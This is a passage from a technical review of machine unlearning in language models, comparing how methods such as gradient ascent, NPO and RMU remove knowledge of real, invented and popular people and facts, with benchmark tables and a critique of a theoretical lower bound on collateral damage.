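| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.8 | 23.6 | 50.1 | 49.8 |
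| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.1 | 21.9 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 59.2 | 32.2 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.2 | 11.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.1 | 33.9 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.8 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.2 | 58.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 74.1 | 60.9 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
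| Average | 64.7 | 33.8 | 62.8 | 63.3 |

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent without a retain set destroyed the model. Its scores near 60 on PIQA and WinoGrande are not far above guessing, since each question has two options. Yet in the RWKU experiments by Jin and colleagues, the same method lowered MMLU by less than a point. Choi and colleagues trained on hundreds of questions per target at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the top of the range that Jin and colleagues searched. The damage to the rest of the model depends at least as much on the amount of training and the learning rate as on the choice of method.

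Opt-Out and NPO with a retain set both avoided collapse. Adding the distance penalty raised the average capability score by half a point, which could be noise with only five people. It improved forgetting more clearly, raising the combined score from 82.6 to 87.8. Two other distances did somewhat worse. Euclidean distance scored 81.5 for forgetting and 63.0 for capability, and Chebyshev distance, which measures only the largest change, scored 86.3 and 62.2. Manhattan distance, which adds up all the changes, restrained the model so strongly that it forgot almost nothing. The comparison therefore partly reflects the strength of each penalty as well as the kind of distance.

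On Phi-3.5 Mini, Opt-Out lowered the MMLU score only from 68.7 to 68.0 and the average of the eight tests from 65.0 to 63.4. The LAMBADA score fell the most, from 65.1 to 58.2.

Writing may suffer more than these averages suggest. On Llama 3.1, ROUGE-L recall on held-out general instructions fell from 47.7 to 35.9, even though the model had trained on 50,000 similar instructions. That score measures overlap with reference answers, so a change of style could account for some of the drop. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that Opt-Out can produce gibberish, and they suggest combining it with refusal training or replacing such outputs with automated responses.

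### Why the retain set needs the neighbours

General instructions alone didn't protect what the model knew about the target's neighbours. Choi and colleagues trained with and without questions about these neighbours and averaged the results over five methods. Leaving the questions out made little difference to forgetting or to the eight capability tests, but it significantly lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep.

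The small-step formula for gradient ascent shows why. Suppose each update raises the loss on the forget set $F$ and lowers it on the retain set $R$, with weight $\lambda_R$. The loss on neighbour questions $N$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(N) \approx \eta\left(\langle g_F, g_N\rangle - \lambda_R\langle g_R, g_N\rangle\right)$$

The first term is the damage from forgetting, which is large when the target and the neighbours share directions in the weights. Only the second term can offset it. If the retain set consists of recipes and letters of complaint, $g_R$ probably has little in common with $g_N$, so the second term is close to zero. If the retain set consists of questions about the neighbours, the second term is large.

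*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports that, measured by ROUGE-L, the model's answers moved furthest from the original model's on retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set. Its proposed method therefore samples those examples more often during retain training. For Stephen King, that might mean sampling examples about Stanley Kubrick and Peter Straub more often than examples about photosynthesis.

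Training on neighbours also makes their scores harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues train and test on different questions about the same neighbours. On Phi-3.5, the average probability of correct answers about the neighbours rose from 11.3% before unlearning to 54.1% after Opt-Out. Unlearning Cristiano Ronaldo presumably doesn't teach a model about Lionel Messi, so the extra training on questions about neighbours must have raised the score. That increase could hide damage to the model's knowledge of people and subjects outside the retain set.

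### What an unchanged exam score can hide

In the RWKU experiments on Llama 3, MMLU barely distinguished the mildest unlearning method from the most destructive, though papers on unlearning often use it to show that a method is harmless. The methods in the first table left MMLU scores between 63.6 and 65.5, while neighbour scores ranged from 42.6 to 79.0 and trivia scores from 17.9 to 59.3.

One reason is that MMLU may not test the knowledge that was lost. It covers subjects such as law, physics and medicine and may contain no questions about King's films, so a model could forget all of those films without scoring lower. Jin and colleagues also used only 171 MMLU questions for each person, too few to reveal slight damage from removing one person. Each question is worth about 0.6 points, and at an accuracy of about 66%, chance variation in which questions are drawn gives a standard error of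 3.6 points. Averaging over 100 people and reusing the same questions before and after unlearning both reduce this problem.

The measured damage also depends on the test's format. MMLU supplies the possible answers, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave them instead of reading what it wrote. A model can pass such a test even if it can't produce the answers on its own. Activation steering lowered the MMLU score by less than a point but cut the trivia score, for which the model must supply the answers, by two thirds.

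Research on removing dangerous knowledge shows the same blind spot. Ko and colleagues generated harmless questions from words in harmful texts that models had unlearned. For example, "mix" in bomb-making instructions could lead to a question about cooking. Up to 75.2% of these questions drew replies with the lowest possible rating, although the original model could answer them. This is stronger evidence than their 98.7% figure, because they did not use the unlearned model's failures to choose these questions. When they added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new gaps appeared elsewhere. In *RA²* (2026), changing one setting lowered a score for adjacent knowledge from 41.8% to 37.0% but left MMLU nearly unchanged.

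A sharp fall in MMLU is still useful evidence of damage, but a method that did nothing would also leave the score unchanged. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), NPO applied to all of Llama 3.2's weights raised perplexity only from 12.9 to 13.2, but it also lowered the score on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions only from 39.7 to 35.9. Gradient ascent, limited to three layers, brought that score down to 1.6 but raised perplexity to 976. Limited damage is impressive only when the model has forgotten a lot, and the damage must also be low in written answers about neighbours that were not in the retain set.

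## Are real people harder to forget than invented ones?

Real people are usually harder to forget than invented ones in direct comparisons, although the clearest differences come from models that take images as well as text. Chew and colleagues made the most careful comparison with GEMMU, a benchmark from October 2026. It includes real people whom two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, knew from pretraining. The researchers also trained the models on 40 invented people from *CLEAR* (2024), an earlier benchmark with computer-generated portraits and biographies of people such as Adetoun Davis, born in Lagos in 1941. A second comparison used real landmarks, such as Berlin Cathedral, and 40 invented ones, such as Scarlet Whispers Abbey.

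Chew and colleagues applied NPO to every group with identical settings and tracked how well the models answered questions about pictures of the targets. Scores for the invented people and landmarks fell sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while scores for the real ones fell much more slowly. This pattern appeared in both models and in an average over eight unlearning methods. The gap was smaller in that average because some methods removed almost nothing and others made the model collapse.

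A slow decline doesn't prove that something is hard to forget, since a higher learning rate or more training might speed it up. A better measure of difficulty is how much else the model has lost by the time the target is gone, but these curves track only the target.

### New pictures and better settings

GEMMU has five training images and ten test images of each person or thing, with reworded questions for the test. Many earlier benchmarks tested forgetting on the same images used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues found that this can make a method look too good. A model could seem to have forgotten more about the targets and kept more about everything else when tested on the training images than on new ones. The difference was much smaller for questions without images. Photographs of the same landmark vary a lot, so a model may learn to fail on five pictures of Tokyo Tower and still recognize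 a sixth.

Settings also affect which method looks best. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly beat gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which had almost no effect. At five times that rate, gradient ascent with the penalty did much better than RMU. The researchers therefore searched for good settings separately for each of nine methods. The best two were among the oldest. One was gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The other was SCRUB, which pushes predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close to the original model's on the retain set. But on LLaVA, gradient ascent with a retain set reduced accuracy on more than the targets. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 4.3% for real targets and from 72.3% to 48.5% for things the model was meant to keep.

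NPO came last on both models, lowering accuracy on the targets only to 72.1% on LLaVA. The researchers chose settings on the real concepts and reused them for the invented ones, so the slow decline for real people can't be explained by settings tuned for invented ones. However, their selection rule rewarded retention as well as forgetting, and it may have favored settings so gentle that they removed only fragile knowledge. In that case, the curves would reflect how fragile the invented knowledge was more than how hard it is to remove a celebrity.

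### Twenty celebrities and fifty invented people

*PULSE* also measures how much forgetting damages a model's general abilities. It fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 invented people and then tried to remove 50 of them. It also picked 45 celebrities whom the original model knew well and tried to remove 20. There were ten questions about each person, half of them with a photograph. Removing the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

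That difference is very large, but the two experiments may not have used the same kind of training. The researchers describe using low-rank training for the invented people but don't mention it for the celebrities. If they changed many more weights in the celebrity experiment, that could explain much of the damage. A loss of over 90% also means the model had practically collapsed, so the result doesn't show how much damage a gentler removal of the same celebrities would have done.

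In a further experiment, apparently on the invented people, the drop in the MMBench score depended heavily on which weights were trained. When the researchers applied gradient ascent to both the language model and the projection, which converts image features into a form the language model can use, the score fell from 75.1 to 71.1, or about 5%. When they trained only the language model to forget the same people, the score fell to 48.8, or 35%.

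The forgetting wasn't selective among invented people either. When the researchers trained both parts, accuracy on picture questions fell from 78.0% to 9.6% for the people to forget and from 70.0% to 14.8% for the people to keep. MMBench has no questions about invented people, so it doesn't measure this damage.

### Does the same hold without pictures?

A model can lose the link between a face and a name and still have the facts about the person. In the same *PULSE* experiment, accuracy on questions about people the model was meant to forget fell to 9.6% when the questions included a photograph, but only to 35.2% when they were text-only. RMU produced a larger gap in GEMMU. It cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the targets from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy on questions that named the targets fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%.

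GEMMU's curves for real and invented people come from questions with images, so the rapid drop for invented people may partly reflect a weak link between a new face and a name. Text-only models have no such link. The gap is unlikely to be the same size in those models, though they might still forget invented people faster.

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-only comparison, though not one between real and invented people. It compares removing 40 pretrained facts about real authors and the world with removing 20 facts learned in fine-tuning from PISTOL, a dataset of invented sales and employment contracts. The table gives ROUGE-1, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in any order.

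| Method | Model | Pretrained, to forget | Pretrained, to keep | Fine-tuned, to forget | Fine-tuned, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama 2 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| DPO towards refusals | Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
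| | Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent erased both sets of pretrained facts but kept most of the contract facts that the model should keep, which agrees with the results from image models. AlphaEdit, a method from research on correcting facts in models, restricts its changes to directions in the weights that should leave other knowledge alone. It had the opposite result, preserving pretrained facts much better than contract facts on both models, as did DPO on Mistral. The answer therefore depends on the method, but the table can't show how much of any gap comes from pretraining, because the two datasets also differ in subject and in the number of facts to remove.

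Two other text-only studies report success on pretrained knowledge. One of them, *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), introduced LUNAR, which redirects the activations for a target towards those for questions the model already declines to answer. The paper reports that this works on both pretrained and fine-tuned data. But LUNAR did badly in the recovery tests that Mahmood and colleagues ran on real musicians.

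*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* applies the same two tests to real people and to the invented authors in TOFU. One test hides the person's name in a passage about them and asks the model to supply it, and the other asks for a fact such as a place of birth. The paper reports complete forgetting for both kinds of people without harm to unrelated knowledge. However, both tests check only the model's answers. In Deeb and Roger's relearning experiments, which also used only text, pretrained facts came back but invented birthdays mostly did not.

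### A lower bound on the cost

Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove. Let $s_T(\theta)$ measure the knowledge of the target in a model with weights $\theta$, for example by the average log-probability of the right answers, and let $s_H(\theta)$ measure its knowledge of other things. The model has forgotten the target once $s_T$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. The knowledge of other things lost in moving from the original weights $\theta_0$ to new weights $\theta_u$ is $s_H(\theta_0) - s_H(\theta_u)$.

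For knowledge added by fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. It was never trained on the target, so restoring it meets the threshold, and the drop in $s_H$ is $s_H(\theta_0) - s_H(\theta_0) = 0$.

For pretrained knowledge, $\theta_0$ already knows the target. Its target score has to fall by at least $\gamma = s_T(\theta_0) - \tau$, which is positive. Write $\delta$ for the change in the weights. The proof makes three assumptions about models in some neighbourhood of $\theta_0$:

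1. The target score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the weights move.
2. Small changes can't improve other knowledge quickly, because the gradient of $s_H$ at $\theta_0$ has a length of at most $\varepsilon_0$.
3. Every change carries a penalty that grows with the square of its size:

$$s_H(\theta_0+\delta) \le s_H(\theta_0) + \langle \nabla s_H(\theta_0), \delta\rangle - \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \qquad \mu > 0$$

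By the first assumption, the weights must move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$ for the model to forget the target. The other two limit how much knowledge can survive the move. In the most favorable direction, the improvement is at most $\varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert$, so

$$s_H(\theta_0) - s_H(\theta_u) \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The right-hand side is zero when $\lVert\delta\rVert = 2\varepsilon_0/\mu$ and rises after that. If $\gamma/K$ is already beyond this point, the lowest possible value comes from the shortest move that achieves the forgetting. Putting in $\gamma/K$ for the distance gives

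$$s_H(\theta_0) - s_H(\theta_u) \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} = \frac{\gamma}{K}\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{2K} - \varepsilon_0\right)$$

The bracket is positive only if $\gamma > 2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, which the proof assumes. Below that threshold, the argument doesn't rule out forgetting without damage. If $K = 2$, $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.4. Forgetting by 1 then causes damage of at least 0.075, and forgetting by 2 causes at least 0.4, so doubling the forgetting raises the lower bound more than fivefold.

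### Do the assumptions hold?

The first assumption is mild, because some value of $K$ will usually work in a small enough neighbourhood. But $K$ could be very large in a model with billions of weights, because shifting the weights slightly in the right direction may change an answer completely. If $K$ is ten times larger, the first term in the bound shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10, so the bound may disappear.

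The second assumption reflects the idea that a pretrained model is close to the best it can be on other knowledge. Results from GEMMU make this doubtful. After refusal training, LLaVA's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about pictures of the targets fell from 51.6% to 6.1%. On the retained concepts it rose from 40.4% to 87.8%, presumably because the model had trained on other images of them. The original model was clearly far from its best on those concepts, though the assumption could still hold for knowledge that nobody retrains, or for much smaller changes to the weights.

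Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong and that the bound is therefore conditional. That assumption requires every possible change to the weights to carry a penalty, but some changes have no effect. In the attention part of a model, for instance, scaling one table of weights up slightly and the next table down to match leaves every output the same. If the gradient of $s_H$ is zero, a single change like this rules out any positive $\mu$.

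The assumption would be more believable if it applied only to changes that make the model forget the target. But that would amount to assuming the proposition's conclusion, that forgetting the target harms other knowledge.

The result for fine-tuned knowledge is also limited, because restoring the earlier weights deletes everything the model learned in fine-tuning. On TOFU, this would remove all 200 authors, when the task is to remove at most 20 and keep the others. The measured harm is zero only because $s_H$ leaves out the other authors. Unlearning methods also don't normally have access to the earlier weights, so gradient ascent may not find this solution even though it exists.

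A model might be able to forget a celebrity, too, without losing other knowledge. A model retrained without any text about Stephen King could know as much about everything else as the original does. The bound, if it holds, implies only that no such model is close to the original.

### Mentions, links or shallow storage?

The image comparisons differ both in whether the people are real and in when the model learned about them, since the real people come from pretraining and the invented ones from fine-tuning. Separating these two effects requires invented people whom a model learned about in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 500 billion words or word pieces, with invented biographies mixed in, and trained a second model in the same way without the biographies. Each biography gave nine attributes, such as a name, nationality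 and birthday.

*Hubble* tested three unlearning methods, searching for good settings for each, on biographies that appeared 256 times in the pretraining data. The aim was to remove half of these biographies and keep the other half. No method removed the chosen people and spared the rest. Each one shifted the model towards the version trained without any of the biographies. So invented people can be hard to remove selectively too. But *Hubble* didn't include people added by fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed to the difficulty. Its biographies also follow a template, which may make them harder to tell apart than the lives of real celebrities.

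One popular explanation for the gap is that real people have more links with other knowledge. *PULSE* suggests this for its celebrities but doesn't test it. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024), the paper that introduced PISTOL, varied the number of links among its invented contracts. On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent's error score (lower is better) was 43.0 with few links and 57.6 with many. Methods based on preference training were less sensitive to the number of links. The model learned all of these facts in fine-tuning, so links can make forgetting harder even when the facts don't come from pretraining.

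Forgetting can also damage facts that have no meaningful link to the forgotten ones. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a very small model from scratch on artificial facts about up to 120,000 subjects. Each subject had six attributes, all chosen at random in the simplest version. It was still difficult to make the model forget one attribute for all subjects without severely damaging the rest. They had chosen the amount of data to fill the model roughly to capacity, so unrelated facts probably had to share weights. A larger model may have more room to store them separately.

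Another explanation is that fine-tuning stores facts shallowly. Wu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on TOFU-style questions assigned the right answers a probability of 0.99 in the training wording but only 0.12 in new wording. On their other dataset, where each fact is a plain sentence, Llama 2 assigned 0.95 in the training wording and 0.47 in new wording. Training on three paraphrases of each sentence raised the latter to 0.68.

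Wu and colleagues found that training on the three paraphrases made unlearning more effective. If shallow storage were the only reason invented people are easy to forget, the paraphrases should have made the facts harder to remove. Pretraining data restates a celebrity's facts far more than three times, though, so the effect might reverse with thousands of paraphrases.

Models can also store facts shallowly in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. *Hubble*'s model learned its biographies in pretraining from exact repeats. It could supply missing details almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. With many repetitions, a version trained on paraphrases did better on name-only prompts.

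Fine-tuning can also store facts quite deeply if the text is varied enough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents about a single false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the claim in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. It mostly kept such beliefs when told that it had been fine-tuned on something false, and its activations for many of these claims resembled those for true statements. It held claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, less firmly.

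The study tests adding facts but not removing them. An obvious next experiment would be to teach a model about an invented film star in this way, then try to make it forget the star. If the invented star proved as hard to remove as a real one, that would show that the usual brief fine-tuning explains much of the gap between real and invented people.

How often a person is mentioned could also matter, since Krishnan and colleagues found that frequently mentioned facts are harder to remove. Celebrities and newly added people differ in this too, so GEMMU and *PULSE* can't rule out frequency as an explanation.

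Recent learning alone is unlikely to explain why invented people would be easier to forget. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders and then unlearned one of them, a set of polite refusals. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had been learned last. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 2.9 when they had been learned last and by 7.2 to 14.9 in the other orders. Refusals aren't facts about people, but if the same held for people, TOFU's usual procedure, which unlearns invented authors right after the model learns about them, would make those authors harder to forget.

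### What invented people are good for

Although invented people differ from celebrities, they allow much better measurements, partly because the reference model takes so little computing to make. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) ran all of its TOFU experiments on two graphics processors. *Hubble* needed about 200,000 processor-hours for its models and still didn't produce a reference model for any real person.

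Researchers also know exactly what a model has learned about invented people. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) used GPT to score two models' answers to questions about its invented people. The models scored 0.07 and 0.09 before fine-tuning and 85.8 and 82.1 afterwards, so they had almost no earlier knowledge that could affect the results.

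The boundary between what to forget and what to keep is also clearer for invented people. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether a model that has to forget the Harry Potter books should also forget discussion of them on wikis and blogs. That question doesn't arise for an invented author, because no wikis or blogs discuss one. Invented people also have no privacy to violate, and *CLEAR* points out that researchers can share their portraits freely.

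For these reasons, invented people are a good choice for questions that need tight control. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses TOFU and removes only 1% of its authors, to imitate a request from a few individuals. Invented people are also useful for ruling methods out, since there is little reason to trust a method with famous real people if it can't remove two invented authors while keeping the other 198.

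Success on invented people is weaker evidence that a method works, because the usual procedure teaches each fact in fixed wording and the method may only have to disrupt that wording. But testing on invented people can also make a method look worse. The LUNAR paper reports that pretrained models are often much better than fine-tuned ones at responding "I don't know" when asked about something fictitious, so a method that relies on this ability could do worse on TOFU than on a real person.

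The reference model is less of a fixed standard than it seems, because the order of training matters. Yu and colleagues show this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Take two models that trained on the same data in a different order, and let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between their weights after $t$ steps of gradient ascent on $k$ forget examples. With the inputs of those examples in a table $X$ and a learning rate of $\eta$, the right answers cancel out and

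$$\Delta_{t+1} = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)\Delta_t$$

where $I$ leaves $\Delta_t$ unchanged. Any difference in a direction that the forget examples use grows at every step, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. After enough steps they can't both match the same retrained model. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone. In a TOFU experiment the order of training is at least known and fixed, but a method that comes close to the reference model there may not do so in a model with a different history.

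*Revisiting the Past* also found TOFU's statistical comparison with the reference model so sensitive that it often gave very low values, which made methods hard to compare. The paper therefore left that score out of its main tables.

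## Are the most famous people the hardest to forget?

The most famous people are probably the hardest to forget, but most of the evidence is indirect. Facts that appear often in pretraining text, as a celebrity's best-known facts do, tend to be harder to remove than rare ones. But the two main studies of this effect mostly use invented people, capital cities, books and other trivia. One of them also doesn't separate the effect of a fact's popularity from the effect of when the model learned it.

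### Ten times as many biographies

To control how often each person appeared in the training data, Krishnan and colleagues trained four small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences covering the person's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. A sixth of the people formed the high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's. Another sixth was the low-count comparison group.

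The training text also included questions and answers about half of the 10,000 people, none of whom were in these two groups. This taught the models to answer questions about people who appeared only in biographies. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on questions about either group and close to 99% on completing biography sentences.

The researchers then made a model forget one attribute, such as the employer, for everyone in one group. They trained only on question-answer pairs, with the loss

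$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(a_F \mid q_F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(a_R \mid q_R) + \delta\,\mathcal{L}(q_F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(q_R)$$

where $q$ and $a$ are questions and answers, $F$ marks the forget set and $R$ the retain set. The last two terms keep the questions themselves probable, which made training more stable, so the only text the loss pushes away is the answer.

On the smallest model, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when completing biography sentences, the model kept about 20 points more for the high-count group than for the low-count group. A question-only test would have missed this difference. Gradient ascent and SimNPO gave similar results. With refusal training, however, completion stayed at 98% or more for both groups. This resembles rejection tuning on RWKU, which left most fill-in-the-blank answers in place.

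The high-count group was harder to unlearn at every model size. Larger models lost more of the answers to questions but kept more of the biography completions, so the gap between the two tests grew with size. The largest model had only 210 million weights, about a fortieth as many as Llama 3 8B, so this trend may not continue in the models people use.

The two groups differed in variety of wording as well as frequency. Krishnan and colleagues made the extra biographies by putting the same facts into new sentence templates, so a high-count person was described in about ten wordings and a low-count person in one. The completion test also used new templates, which may have favored people whose biographies had been worded in several ways.

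But in experiments by Wu and colleagues, varied wording didn't make fine-tuned facts harder to remove. Unlearning worked at least as well after training on paraphrases in 44 of 48 comparisons. This makes it somewhat more likely that the number of repetitions caused the difference in GPT-2.

### Counting facts in a real corpus

Krishnan and colleagues also tested real facts on OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the subject and answer of a question, such as "China" and "Beijing", appeared within 200 words or word pieces of each other. They then grouped the questions by whether this count was low, medium or high.

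| Questions | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Example from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | Aruba, China |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | *Dead to the World*, *Twilight* |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | Publisher of *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*, mother of Jesus |

They unlearned up to 100 facts from either the low or the high group and used the medium group as the retain set. In one test, they asked the model a paraphrased question and scored its answer. In the other, they showed the model the question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

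For a similar loss of general ability, written answers deteriorated more for low-count facts than for high-count ones. In some runs, answers about high-count facts deteriorated as much, but the true-or-false score for those facts never dropped below 99%. A model could therefore fail to name Beijing and still judge "Beijing" to be correct. Krishnan and colleagues report lower scores for low-count facts on both tests in all their experiments. For books, though, they highlight the difference only in written answers after gradient ascent and only in the true-or-false test after refusal training.

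As the researchers describe the true-or-false test, every answer they showed the model about the forgotten facts was correct, so a model that always preferred "True" would get a perfect score. Such a preference can't explain why low-count facts scored lower, but it could inflate the 99%. The result would be more convincing if the test included wrong answers, such as Shanghai for the capital of China.

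The counts are also imperfect measures of how often a model read a fact. The low-count books include *Othello*, with 128 matches, because the question used its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. Several high-count Wikipedia questions ask which continent a country is in, which a model could often guess even after forgetting the answer. The capitals are a fairer comparison because every question has the same form. But even the low-count capitals typically appeared near their countries thousands of times, so the comparison is between common facts and extremely common ones.

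### Popular and rare facts in UNLamb

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views rather than by counts from pretraining text. Their test set, UNLamb, contains 11,600 questions from PopQA, ranked by the average monthly views of the subject's page. In the main experiments, they tried to remove either the 1,160 most popular facts or the 1,160 least popular, and used the middle 80% to measure what the model retained.

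They first fine-tuned each model on all 11,600 facts. They then ran every unlearning method for two passes through the forget set, with the same settings for rare and popular facts. The table gives ROUGE-L recall before and after unlearning.

| Model and method | Facts to forget | Score on those facts | Score on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, gradient ascent | Rare | 0.46 to 0.25 | 0.50 to 0.40 |
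| | Popular | 0.91 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | Rare | 0.97 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 0.87 |
| | Popular | 1.00 to 0.19 | 0.99 to 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | Rare | 0.97 to 0.76 | 0.99 to 0.94 |
| | Popular | 1.00 to 0.41 | 0.99 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | Rare | 0.97 to 0.73 | 0.99 to 0.62 |
| | Popular | 1.00 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 0.60 |

On Google's Gemma model, gradient ascent lowered the score by 46% for rare facts and only 6% for popular ones. But the run on popular facts also left the retained facts untouched, so it seems to have hardly changed the model. This may be because gradient ascent starts slowly on answers to which the model assigns a high probability. An answer with a probability of 0.5 is initially pushed down ten times as hard as one with a probability of 0.95. Popular facts might therefore need more training before their score starts to fall, without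 more harm to the retained facts once it does.

Llama gave the opposite result for forgetting, with gradient ascent removing far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. But the model then scored only 41% on the retained facts, compared with 87% after removing rare facts. On retained questions about the same subjects as the forgotten ones, the score fell to 0.32 for popular subjects and 0.84 for rare ones. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove because pretraining stores them redundantly. Redundancy could explain why popular facts were harder to remove in Gemma, but it doesn't explain why more of them than of the rare facts were removed in Llama.

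### The cost at equal forgetting

The 41% and the 87% come from runs that forgot very different amounts. A fairer comparison would hold either the forgetting or the damage constant, and one of Borisiuk and colleagues' other experiments makes this possible. They combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, weighted by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ protects more of the retained knowledge. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

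| $\lambda$ | Rare facts to forget | Facts retained | Popular facts to forget | Facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

With $\lambda = 0.3$, both runs kept 94% on the retained facts, but the score on the facts to forget was 0.68 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones. Popular facts were therefore slightly easier to remove at the same level of retention. The result was similar when 15% of the facts were to be forgotten, using the settings that Borisiuk and colleagues recommend for larger forget sets. Removing about half of the popular facts left 84% on the retained facts, and removing slightly more than half of the rare ones left 73%, although the two runs used different methods.

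The RMU results support the opposite conclusion, because RMU did about the same damage in both cases but removed much less of the popular knowledge. So whether popular facts are harder to remove without damage seems to depend on the method.

The table shows that unlearning popular facts is harder to control than unlearning rare ones. When $\lambda$ was lowered from 0.4 to 0.1, the popular facts went from almost intact to mostly forgotten, while the result for rare facts changed by only 0.09. Someone removing popular facts would have to choose the settings more carefully, especially since all these experiments used a single random seed.

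### Popular, or learned earlier?

Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 0.05 on the least popular 15% of UNLamb's facts and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. Almost all the rare facts were new to it, while it had learned about half of the popular ones in pretraining. Comparing rare and popular facts therefore partly compares fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge, and Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuned knowledge disappears faster. This could account for the Gemma result even if popularity had no effect of its own.

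Fine-tuning also makes the 41% harder to interpret. The model learned many of the retained facts in the same short round of training as the facts it had to forget. Gradient ascent may have damaged what the model had just learned much more than its older knowledge. Removing popular facts lowered Llama's MMLU score only from 0.670 to 0.659, although MMLU can miss the loss of specific facts. A company removing facts from a pretrained model would be trying to keep knowledge from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, so it should not expect the same losses.

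Borisiuk and colleagues also report that the popularity effect grows with model size. This is hard to judge because their models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights had little knowledge of the rare facts to lose, scoring only 0.16 and 0.21 on them even after fine-tuning.

A cleaner version of UNLamb would skip the fine-tuning and keep only facts that the model already knew. The scores before fine-tuning suggest that this would have left roughly 940 popular facts but only about 90 rare ones in the 15% sets. The OLMo experiment comes closer to this design because it applied unlearning directly to a finished model, so I give it more weight than UNLamb on whether frequency makes pretrained facts harder to remove.

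### A famous person has obscure facts too

UNLamb ranks facts by the popularity of their subject, so an obscure fact about France would count as popular. Ranking facts about people this way has the same problem, since Stephen King's authorship of *The Shining* must appear in far more documents than his mother's maiden name. If frequency makes facts hard to remove, unlearning King should remove the maiden name first and the novels last, but an average over all his facts would not show this order.

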